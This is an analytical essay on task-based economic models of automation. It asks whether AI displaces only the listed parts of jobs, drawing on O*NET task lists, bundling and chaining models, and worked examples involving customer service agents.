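# Task-based models of automation and the claim that displacement reaches only the visible parts of occupations

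## Tasks, jobs and the claim about visible work

Economists who study automation usually begin by dividing work into tasks. A task is a unit of work activity that produces some output and that an employer can assign to either a person or a machine, such as checking an invoice or fitting a windscreen. A job is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. Researchers can then judge which of an occupation's tasks a machine could do and add up the results. Many forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect employment use these totals.

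Critics reply that the inventories leave out much of what people do at work. Some go further and argue that machines take over only the part of a job that somebody has written down, while the rest keeps the worker employed. That argument is partly right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### What a customer service agent does

About 2.8 million people worked as customer service representatives in the United States in 2024. The standard American inventory of their work is O*NET, the Department of Labor's occupational database, whose public site, O*NET OnLine, lists 13 tasks for the occupation. Representatives tell customers about products, take orders, keep records of each contact, work out charges, refund money, pass on complaints they cannot settle and try to sell extra services. A written inventory like this is a task list. Work that appears on it is listed work,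 and work that representatives do but that does not appear on it is unlisted work.

None of the 13 tasks O*NET lists is calming down an angry caller, yet 42 per cent of the workers who answered its survey deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day. That figure appears on the same web page under working conditions, and the page also lists empathy and self-control as traits that suit the job. O*NET therefore records anger as something agents put up with, but does not list soothing it as part of their work. Agents may also do duller unlisted work, such as guessing what is wrong from a caller's muddled description, or remembering that the billing system charges people twice if they move house mid-month and warning a new colleague about it.

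An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or substantially speed up. If a language model could handle 8 of the agent's 13 tasks, a simple score would be 62 per cent. Displacement means the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, and job displacement is the loss of employment that may or may not follow. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that exposure measures assess whether automation is technically feasible, but not the costs, laws and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt it. They consider it still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for the workers concerned.

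### From occupations to tasks

Before task-based models, economists treated the economy as a single production function that turned capital and labour into output. Later versions split labour into skilled and unskilled, which helped explain why firms that bought computers also employed more graduates. Economists usually called this skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that the name merely labelled the correlation, and asked what computers do.

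The three economists looked at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, which is not the everyday meaning of the word. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine in this sense. Most adults can read the scrawl on a cheque without thinking, but that task was nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for it. The economists argued that computers would substitute for people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving problems and persuading others.

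To test this, they joined data on American workers from 1960 to 1998 to job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the government inventory that preceded O*NET. From the 1970s, labour input of routine tasks fell and that of nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks rose. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before most of the computers arrived. They estimate that task changes explain 60 per cent of the shift in relative demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations. An occupation can therefore keep its title, and even its headcount, while the work itself changes.

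Autor and colleagues described the tasks that resisted programming with a line from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi was describing tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A driver's skill is an example, since no amount of theory about motorcars will replace it. In a 2014 paper, David Autor named the observation Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain a pattern in employment. Computers had reduced mid-paid clerical and production work, whose rules people could spell out. High-paid professional work and low-paid manual service work had held up better, because both depend on judgement or dexterity that nobody had managed to codify.

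This account worked well for computers that needed written rules, but machine learning has badly weakened it, because a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer suffices for generative AI, because models can now follow implicit rules that they learn from very large datasets. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading handwritten cheques as examples of what computers could not do, and machines now do both.

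Tacit work, the subject of Polanyi's paradox, is easily confused with unlisted work, the subject of the claim about visible work. Driving is tacit, yet it is the main item on any list of what a taxi driver does. The agent's warning to a colleague about double charges is unlisted, though anyone could write it down. Some work is both, and reading a caller's mood is probably the best example. But a task can also be unlisted for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as being rare, too obvious to mention, or specific to one firm.

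The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed the task approach into its current standard form, in which firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In their account, displacement is counteracted by reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that automation reaches only the visible parts of an occupation may mean three things. It may mean that exposure scores are wrong because the task lists behind them are incomplete, which is a point about measurement. It may mean that machines take over only listed work, which is a point about what machines can do or what firms use them for. Or it may mean that unlisted work keeps the worker employed, which is a prediction about hiring and firing. People who have shown the first often write as though they had shown all three.

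In an invented example, a company has 100 agents who each work 40 hours a week, 30 on listed tasks and 10 on unlisted ones. New software can do 18 of each agent's 30 listed hours and none of the unlisted ones. A score that weights listed tasks by time is 60 per cent, but the software can do only 18 of the 40 hours, or 45 per cent of the work. The score is too high and machines do only listed work, so two of the three readings hold.

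The third still fails. The company needs 22 hours of human work where it used to need 40, so if the number of calls stays the same, 55 of the 100 agents can do it all. All the unlisted work remains, and it now fills about 45 per cent of each remaining agent's week, up from 25 per cent, but 45 people have lost their jobs. To keep all 100, the company would need about 82 per cent more work of the same kind.

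Suppose the software can also do 8 of the 10 unlisted hours, because it has learned from recordings how good agents talk to upset customers. It can then do 26 of the 40 hours, or 65 per cent, so the score of 60 per cent is now too low, and the company needs 35 agents. The lists are just as incomplete as before, and the other two readings are both wrong. We can infer from an incomplete list that the score is wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

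Jobs can also survive if machines do unlisted tasks. Software might one day do every step of an audit, listed or unlisted, and the client's bank might still insist that a named accountant sign it and answer for it in court. That accountant would keep a job because a person must be liable for the audit, whether or not "sign the audit" appears on a task list.

### Visible to whom

The word "visible" raises another difficulty, because one observer may see work that another misses. In a lecture, *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologist Leigh Star said, "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." Star argued that people see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and that these indicators change with the context. In the article of the same title that Star wrote with Anselm Strauss, as summarised by the podcast Talking About Organizations,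 only the product of the work may be visible, or only the worker, or neither. Sociologists call work invisible when it is not recognised as work by managers or customers, or in records, which is a separate question from whether a task list includes it.

Different observers see different parts of a customer service agent's work. The compilers of a task list want statements that hold across thousands of employers, so they leave out the quirks of any one billing system. A manager sees the number of calls, their length and perhaps a satisfaction rating, and may mistake a long conversation spent calming a customer for slowness. The customer hears the reassurance but doesn't see the agent then spend twenty minutes persuading the warehouse to find the parcel. Sociologists call this kind of coordination and repair "articulation work", and it tends to be invisible to nearly everyone except the people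 who do it.

Work can also be visible in a fourth way, through the training data of an AI system. Call centres commonly record their calls. The recordings may capture the agent's tone, the pause before an apology and the phrase that made a furious caller laugh, along with a note of how the call ended. But "recommend improvements in products", one of the 13 tasks O*NET lists for the occupation, may happen in a corridor conversation that nobody records. A system that learns from examples needs a record of the work, and unlisted work can be recorded in far more detail than listed work. This is the main reason to doubt that the limits of automation match the list of tasks. The doubt is weaker for work that is neither listed nor recorded, such as much of what people settle face to face.

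Even trained observers disagreed about the work of directory-assistance operators at a large American telephone company, where different methods of analysis gave different results. *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* (1999) sets out to explain the discrepancy. The operators' calls were brief and highly standardised, so the work did not involve any mysterious expertise.

### What becomes of the unlisted work

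When an employer automates the listed tasks and cuts the job, the unlisted work either moves elsewhere or stops being done. In the simplest case, as in the invented example, a smaller staff keeps doing it. Something close to this happened to travel agents. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and the remaining agents moved towards planning and personalised itineraries. This work proved valuable, but it supported fewer than half as many people. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, employment of travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

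The work can also move to colleagues. If a chatbot answers the phone, the angriest customers may go to the shop counter or email the account manager instead, and staff whose job descriptions don't mention complaints then have to handle them. Payroll figures will not show this, because those staff deal with the complaints during their existing hours. Customers may also do some of the work themselves, unpaid, when they rephrase a problem until the menu accepts it or chase a refund.

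Automation may also reach unlisted work, as with the recorded calls, and sometimes that work is no longer done at all. Autor, Levy and Murnane noted in a footnote that cash machines had supplanted many of the functions of bank tellers although they could not "make polite conversation while tallying change". They called it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does in order to take over the task. The conversation was work of a sort, and customers could enjoy it whether or not a task list mentioned it, but most gave it up to be able to get cash outside banking hours.

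Someone earns a wage for the unlisted work only if it stays with the remaining staff or passes to colleagues, and neither outcome protects the person who used to do it. The amount of work can also change. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed tasks one by one, since the remaining tasks may expand or change character. Soothing callers, for example, could become a premium service with more staff than before. Whether that happens depends on what customers will pay for, and the existence of unlisted work does not guarantee it.

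### Who makes the claim, and who expects AI to reach the rest

The most developed version is in *Messy Jobs* (2026), by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Garicano summarises it in Silicon Continent as "labour markets price jobs, not tasks". A job is a bundle of tasks that one worker does, and what matters is how much it costs to split the bundle. If splitting it costs little, the bundle is weak, and a machine can take over some of the tasks. If splitting it costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and AI helps a worker who still sells the whole service.

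One of their examples is customer service. Wu spent time with a firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised model for two years. It still relied on human agents to recognise what customers left unsaid and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A senior manager said that switching back and forth between the software and a person would take too much coordination. This is decent evidence that the tasks stay bundled at that firm, but it is one manager's judgement without staffing figures, so it doesn't show whether the firm needs as many agents as it used to.

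Garicano, Li and Wu mostly do not claim that machines are unable to do unlisted work, and their argument does not depend on it. Garicano comes closest in a letter of career advice, excerpted on the blog Marginal Revolution, which says that AI turns codified knowledge into a commodity but hardly touches local knowledge. The example is a head of engineering who has to walk the factory floor and persuade a manager to redesign a process. Garicano is more guarded in a July 2026 talk summarised by Markus' Academy, an online seminar series, which identifies unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination costs fall, AI will do more of the tasks, leaving reduced jobs that more people can fill at lower pay. On this account, workers are protected as long as their jobs remain expensive to split.

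Joshua Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) shows that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, when a supervisor handles the difficult calls with the help of software, that unlisted work saves the supervisor's job but not the junior agent's.

Star and Strauss, sociologists of work, wrote about what becomes visible, and to whom, when software enters a workplace. They give strong reasons to distrust any list of an occupation's tasks, but they did not predict that unseen work would keep people employed. The history of unseen work gives little reason to expect this, since employers are rarely eager to pay for work they do not notice.

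Others expect AI to do the rest of the job as well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans", a phrase that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...*, quotes alongside the company's own labour data. Amodei's essay grants that a human touch matters for some tasks, but in a passage quoted by the trade publication CXM World he adds "I'm not sure how many" and says the question is how to find work for nearly everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other desk workers within 12 to 18 months. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some researchers predict AI systems that could function as "drop-in remote workers". Such a system would take over the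 whole job, as a new employee does, including work missing from any task list, so it would no longer matter much which tasks are listed.

Amodei has also made something like the opposite argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei told a press briefing in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill the working day and people become about ten times as productive. This resembles the hopeful version of the claim about unlisted work, except that the remaining 10 per cent may be listed. The argument also depends on demand growing enough to absorb the extra output, and Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. By June the warnings of lasting job losses had returned.

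Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, gave another reason in July 2026 for the lack of mass unemployment so far. No occupation in O*NET has all of its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI model, and complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. The first half of that explanation concerns only the tasks O*NET lists, and it weakens as models improve. If AI comes to handle every listed task, the case that jobs will survive will have to rest on the work O*NET leaves out and on the cost of splitting a job.

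## Economic models of a partly automated job

Unlisted work can protect a worker's job only if it is hard to separate from the tasks a machine takes over. The most widely used economic model of automation explains a good deal but omits this difficulty, which most newer models are designed to include.

### Tasks on a line

In the model of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, making a product takes a range of tasks, which lie on a line in order of how large an advantage people have over machines. Copying figures from one ledger to another might sit near the left end, and settling a dispute with a supplier near the right. Somewhere between them is a threshold, I. Machines can do every task to the left of it, and firms use them there if they cost less than wages. People do everything from I to the right-hand end, N. The line always has a length of one, so if firms spend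 the same amount on every task, the share of income that goes to workers equals the stretch of line they still cover:

wage bill = output × (N − I)

Suppose people cover 0.6 of the line, and new software moves the threshold until they cover 0.5. At the same output, the wage bill falls by a sixth, which is the displacement effect. But the software also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the firm needs more work on the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. In this example, output would have to rise by 20 per cent to restore the wage bill. New tasks can also appear at the right-hand end, where people have the advantage, while obsolete ones drop off the left. This change, called reinstatement, always raises the demand for labour in the model.

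The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a self-checkout till costs nearly as much as a cashier, it takes over the cashier's task but barely lowers the price of groceries. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies and argue that they may be worse for workers than brilliant ones. They attribute the slow growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and sluggish productivity.

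*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses a version of the model with many kinds of worker to compare 500 groups of Americans between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours of work per person by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. Because these are comparisons between groups, they cannot show whether automation left workers as a whole better or worse off. The model also includes ripple effects, in which people who lose their tasks compete for other people's and push down pay in work that has not been automated. The people who do unlisted work may therefore earn less even if none of that work is automated.

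The model does not distinguish listed work from unlisted work. A task missing from every inventory is still a point on the line and may lie on either side of the threshold. More important for the claim about visible work, firms in the model assign each task separately. Tasks in the model affect one another through prices and quantities, but having a machine file insurance claims does not change how well a person talks to the claimants.

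### Ten workers and 400 hours

Ten workers do 400 hours of work a week. If software can do half of those hours and the firm's output stays the same, the remaining 200 hours are work for five people. Suppose instead that the task list covers only 280 of the 400 hours, and that the software can do half of those and none of the unlisted 120. The automated share falls to 35 per cent, 260 hours remain, and the firm needs six and a half workers. Because of the unlisted work, the firm loses three and a half jobs instead of five. To keep all ten workers, it would have to produce about 54 per cent more, since 1 divided by 0.65 is 1.54.

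Whether the firm can sell that much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost, the software is free, and the firm passes every saving on to its customers. It then needs the following number of workers.

| Elasticity of demand | Software does 50% of the hours | Software does 35% of the hours |
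|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15.4 |

Unlisted work reduces the share of a job that is automated, so it dampens the effect on employment in both directions. It saves some jobs when the price elasticity of demand is below one, and when the elasticity is above one, the firm hires fewer extra people. At an elasticity of exactly one, it makes no difference.

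These assumptions are generous. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, automating 35 per cent of the hours lowers the price by 17.5 per cent, and the firm keeps all ten workers only if the elasticity of demand is about 2.2 or higher. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives a more extreme example, in which ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each of them make ten. If people want no more calculators than before, nine of the workers lose their jobs, even though each has become more productive.

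### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In the ten-worker example, the work done in the remaining hours is the same as before. But an agent who no longer has to type up notes may listen to callers more carefully. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this possibility. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name in 1993 to describe production where one bad step spoils the whole product.

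In the model, a job consists of n tasks, and the worker's output is the quality of all of them multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The worker has h hours, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by a constant, a. With the time spread evenly, every task has quality ah/n and output is (ah/n)^n. Now the firm rents machines to do k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ. The worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k tasks that are left, and output becomes

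θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

This is higher than before if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The last factor is less than one whenever the worker keeps at least one task, so output can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse than the worker was.

Suppose an agent splits 40 hours equally between finding the account, diagnosing the fault, calming the caller and writing up the record. The agent does each task at a quality of 1, so output, the product of the four qualities, is 1. A machine then takes over finding the account and writing up the record, each at a quality of 0.8. The agent now spends 20 hours each on diagnosing and calming, which raises the quality of both to 2. Output rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2, or 2.56. Even if the machine were only half as good as the agent at the two clerical tasks, output would stay at 1. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining tasks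 the focus mechanism.

In this model, if nobody does an unlisted task such as calming the caller, the quality of the whole product falls to zero, however well the machine performs the listed tasks. This model gives the strongest support to the idea that the unwritten part of a job keeps a person in it, but only while machines do that part badly. Once a machine can calm callers passably, by the same arithmetic it is better to automate that task too.

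Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks, will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, and that workers' income can rise when firms automate part of a job. But the conclusion about displacement depends on customers buying the extra output. If they want no more than before, about four agents can now supply what ten used to, a cut of about 60 per cent, compared with a simple exposure score of 50 per cent. The four who stay may well earn more.

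The model also assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. That is plausible for a rushed conversation but much less so for one that was already going well. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), most recent models of AI and work, including this one, make the related assumption that workers can shift their effort freely to the remaining tasks. But an agent who is good at paperwork and bad with angry people gains little from having more time for them.

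The size of the gain also shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on how finely the job is divided into tasks. If the machine matches the worker's old quality, automating two of four tasks multiplies output by 4. If each task is split in half, so that the machine does four of eight, output is multiplied by 16, although the job itself is the same.

A job loses its protection when machines reach its last few tasks, and Imas explains why this may happen suddenly. Suppose it costs a firm $10 million to automate one task. If the worker would still have 19 others to do, the firm saves little, but if that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. So firms have the strongest reason to invest when a job has few tasks, or when cheap software has already taken over most of them. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that office workers would become more and more valuable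 and then suddenly lose that value.

Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure. Driving is most of a trucker's job, whereas a consultant does seven or eight different things that depend on one another. The argument depends on how many tasks a job has, and task lists can leave some out. A driver who also notices a shifting load or talks a warehouse into accepting a late delivery is somewhat safer than the list suggests, if those tasks are hard to hand to anyone else.

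### The cost of splitting a job

That last condition is the subject of Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can keep one worker on both tasks and let AI help with one of them, or it can let AI do its task alone and pay a person for the other. Reduced to a comparison of costs, the firm splits the job when

m + r + s < b

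A firm should split a job between AI and a person when m + r + s < b, where m is the cost of AI doing its task alone, r the cost of a person doing the rest, s the cost of splitting the work, and b the cost of one worker doing both with AI's help. Suppose a call-center agent using AI costs $4 a call, AI alone can do the routine part for 50 cents, and a person can do the rest for $2. The firm should split the job unless passing work between the AI and the person costs more than $1.50 a call.

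In a weak bundle, s is small, and the result resembles the upper rows of the table if demand is inelastic enough. The worker keeps a larger share of what customers pay in a strong bundle, where s is large. The model draws on Coase's theory of why firms exist and Becker and Murphy's work on the division of labour, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance.

Writing in Silicon Continent, Garicano names three sources of splitting costs. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a call about a small bug turns out to involve a much harder problem with the account. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. The third, described by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, is the difficulty of telling who contributed what to a joint product. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it is wrong, the client needs to know whom to blame.

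Garicano adds a fourth reason, which comes closest to a theory of unlisted work. A construction contract may require the building to be ready in March without specifying what to do if the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody needs the authority to settle matters that nobody foresaw, and the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this authority residual decision rights. No list can include these decisions in advance. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, thinks this is why firms employ people instead of buying each task separately. A wage buys a worker's willingness to take direction on problems that neither side could specify at the time of hiring.

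These are good reasons to expect that somebody will keep a job, but weaker reasons to expect that everybody will. A building site needs one person to decide which trade gets the wall, whether there are five trades on it or fifteen. And if AI speeds up workers whose jobs are strong bundles, each worker handles more cases, so the firm needs more cases to keep the same number of people.

Garicano compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks to illustrate strong and weak bundles. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would take over the work of accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6 per cent. Garicano considers the clerks'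 work a weak bundle, whereas the accountant interprets the tax law for a particular client and carries the legal risk. The explanation is plausible, but half of the evidence is a forecast. Clerks surely do unlisted work too, though if so, it has not been enough to make their bundle strong.

A strong bundle can fail in two ways. The cost of splitting it may drop, for instance because software becomes able to pass a call to a person with a good summary. Or AI may become able to do both tasks, so the whole job can be automated. Serôdio lists four forces that hold jobs together: coordination costs, multiplying quality, the level of expertise, and what a worker learns from one task about the next. Serôdio accepts that firms will automate once AI can do all of the tasks more cheaply, but thinks that point may come slowly or never, since AI would first have to solve the problems of trust and incomplete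 contracts that led firms to hire people.

### Why the order of steps matters

Both models give reasons to think that people will keep more of a job than a task-by-task count implies, but Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* how people might keep less. They treat production as a sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A worker can do a step by hand, which takes time t^M, or have AI attempt it, which takes the worker time t^A per attempt to write the request and check the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the worker repeats the request until one does, the expected time is t^A/q.

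AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. Its expected human time is

t^A of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where the q's are the success rates of all m steps in the chain. Adding a step makes failure more likely, but it adds no checking. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, runs the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist checks the report and never looks at the fetched data.

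This can give AI a step that people do better. Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker should do the first two and AI only the third. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 units of human time, against 39 with no AI. But if AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds about a quarter of the time, each attempt takes 4 units to check, and the total is only 15.6. So AI does the middle step, even though it fails at it 70 per cent of the time, because bringing in a person for that step would take more human time than trying again.

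Of the ten workers, a firm that assigned each step separately would need nine to produce the same output, and a firm that chained the steps would need four. An exposure score that marked the middle step as safe would be right about that step but would greatly understate the effect on the job.

Much unlisted work connects one task to the next, as when a colleague explains what a half-finished file means or corrects a format before passing it on. If one system does both tasks, some of that work is no longer needed, whether or not a machine could do it well. Demirer and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their model of hand-offs suggests it. Articulation work, which looked like the hardest part to automate, may exist partly because the work is divided among people.

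Whether a chain is worthwhile also depends on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24. An occupation can therefore have a high exposure score but little automation if the steps that AI does badly are scattered through the day. Early records of AI use fit the model, since the steps that AI does tend to be consecutive.

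The protection that scattered steps give can end abruptly. While AI is unreliable, small improvements don't change which arrangement is cheapest. Once reliability crosses a threshold, longer chains become worthwhile and several steps move to AI at once. Demirer and colleagues note in a January 2026 draft that labour demand and wages can shift just as abruptly.

The model depends on a person being able to easily recognise a bad result from the last step alone, then discard it without harm and ask again. These conditions fit a report or a piece of code much better than a phone call to a grieving customer, where nobody can take back the first attempt.

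### Firms that redraw jobs

Over a few years, firms can change the jobs themselves. In Gans's model, tasks differ in how much expertise they require, and a job pays according to its most expert task. Giving easy tasks to an expert therefore wastes expensive time. But if a lower-paid worker does them, the next person has to reconstruct what has already happened, as when a specialist reads the notes and then asks the customer to explain everything again. Firms draw the boundaries between jobs where these two costs balance.

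Automation moves the boundaries between jobs in different directions depending on the machine. If the machine has standard inputs and outputs, so that anyone can feed it and use the result, it splits the job it enters. If running it takes knowledge of the case, the job of the person who has that knowledge may become wider. AI can also redraw jobs without taking over any task, by making it easier to pass on context. In this model, a gradual improvement in technology can noticeably change what people do all day while saving the firm very little, and sudden reorganisations come from standard interfaces or from a change in the number of jobs.

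Gans's result about junior workers follows from the same two costs. Suppose a junior costs $25 an hour and a senior $60. The junior spends 30 minutes on the routine part of each case and passes it to the senior, who needs 5 minutes to catch up and 10 for the difficult part. The case costs $27.50. If the senior did everything, it would take 40 minutes and cost $40. Now suppose software reduces the routine part to 5 minutes of supervision. If the junior supervises, the senior still has to catch up, and the case costs about $17. If the senior supervises, no catching up is needed, and the case costs $15. The senior still spends 15 minutes on each case, and the junior is no longer needed.

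In this example, the bundle protected the senior, but the software took over the junior's task. Anyone who studied only the senior's occupation would find high exposure and stable employment, and might conclude that unlisted judgement had saved the job. Firms that automate junior work this way also need another source of future seniors.

When a job survives automation, its wages and employment need not move together. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automating the easy tasks raises wages but shrinks the pool of people qualified to do the rest, while automating the expert tasks does the reverse. In an earlier abstract of the bundling paper, Gans warns that a study that holds job boundaries fixed can get even the sign of AI's effect on wages wrong. The skill workers were paid for may lose all its value, and one that hardly mattered before may become the main reason to hire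 someone. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) uses this model and the idea of weak bundles to study how freelance work is changing.

Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how good individual workers are at different tasks and project how their pay changes when generative AI takes over some of those tasks. In their projections, moderate exposure benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them. Results vary widely within a single occupation, because people who are good at the remaining tasks gain and the others lose. The return to social skills rises, which benefits an agent who is good with angry callers if the firm still needs that agent.

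### The last ten per cent

In May 2026 Dario Amodei made the hopeful argument that the last tenth of a job expands to fill the day. If software does 90 per cent of the ten workers' hours, 40 hours of work remain, enough for one person. To keep all ten, the firm must sell ten times as much. If wages are its only cost and it passes on all of the savings, the price falls by 90 per cent and an elasticity of one is enough. If wages are half of its costs, the price falls by only 45 per cent and the elasticity has to be about 3.9. The corresponding figure at 35 per cent automation was 2.2, so demand has to respond more strongly to keep all ten workers as automation increases.

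The O-ring model is more hopeful, since the worker can put the extra time into quality. If a job has ten equal tasks and machines do nine of them as well as the worker did, output per worker rises tenfold. Output would not fall even if the machines were a little over a fifth worse than the worker. But the tenfold gain comes entirely from doing the last task ten times as well. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a client's strategy instead of one will probably produce a better strategy, perhaps twice as good. The same clients will still fill the same lawyers' days only if they will pay for ten hours of strategy. If they would rather have the one-hour version at a much lower price, the firm needs a tenth as many lawyers to serve them.

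Gans replied to Amodei in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, and did not reject the argument outright. Lawyers might use the freed time to understand their clients better, and lower prices might bring in people who had gone without a lawyer. But there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers. To tell which will happen, Gans would ask which tasks are exposed, what expertise the remaining work requires, whether freed attention improves that work, whether firms will redesign the job, how elastic demand is, and what the data leave out. Of these questions, Amodei addressed only the one about demand, and he was hopeful about it.

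Payroll data can miss changes in unlisted work. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging, and spends the time saved improving a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer's hours and salary stay the same, although the job has changed a great deal. In other cases, deadlines, ambition or pressure from a manager may lead workers to spend the freed time on work beyond their formal requirements. So the last tenth of a job can expand to fill the day without producing anything that customers pay for. Workers may like this arrangement, but it lasts only as long as the employer tolerates it.

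Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the hopeful assumption in its strongest form, that a job stays with a person as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each task has a 90 per cent chance of being automatable, independently of the others. A job with ten tasks then has a 65 per cent chance of keeping at least one human task, and adding ten unlisted tasks raises that to 88 per cent. If each task instead has a 99 per cent chance of being automatable, the figures drop to about 10 and 18 per cent. Unlisted work helps at every stage, but not much near full automation. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink at that stage because fewer jobs still employ people, while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises.

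The rule also assumes that the last human task still has its own worker. That is reasonable for a village post office with one clerk, which cannot employ a tenth of a clerk. But a call centre with 500 agents can pool the remaining tenth of each agent's work into 50 full-time jobs, unless the calls are hard to pass from one person to another.

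## How official task lists are made and what they leave out

The 120 hours of unlisted work in the ten-worker example was a made-up number. A real figure would require measuring how much of the working week falls outside the official task list, which O*NET does not do. Its surveyors ask workers how often they do each task but not how long it takes, and O*NET's writers chose nearly all of those tasks in advance.

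### From a draft to a core task

O*NET has data on 923 occupations, which represent more than 55,000 jobs according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*. Its task lists are in *Task Statements*, a file with 18,838 rows in release 31.0, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Each list has to fit about 60 differently named jobs, so a statement that fits all of them can't describe any in much detail.

Under O*NET's published procedure, writers research, review, revise and write each task statement, relying mainly on the internet because that should be quicker and cheaper than asking workers directly. A task is therefore much more likely to reach the list if somebody has already described it in writing than if workers teach it to each other by word of mouth.

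Workers then rate the drafts. O*NET (2024) described how it finds these workers in its request to the White House budget office for permission to continue the survey. A contractor, RTI International, draws a sample from about 18 million American workplaces, favouring those likely to employ many people in the occupation. At each workplace that agrees to take part, a contact person gives questionnaires to a random selection of employees. Every worker fills in a short inventory of the occupation's tasks and one of three longer questionnaires, on knowledge, general work activities or working conditions.

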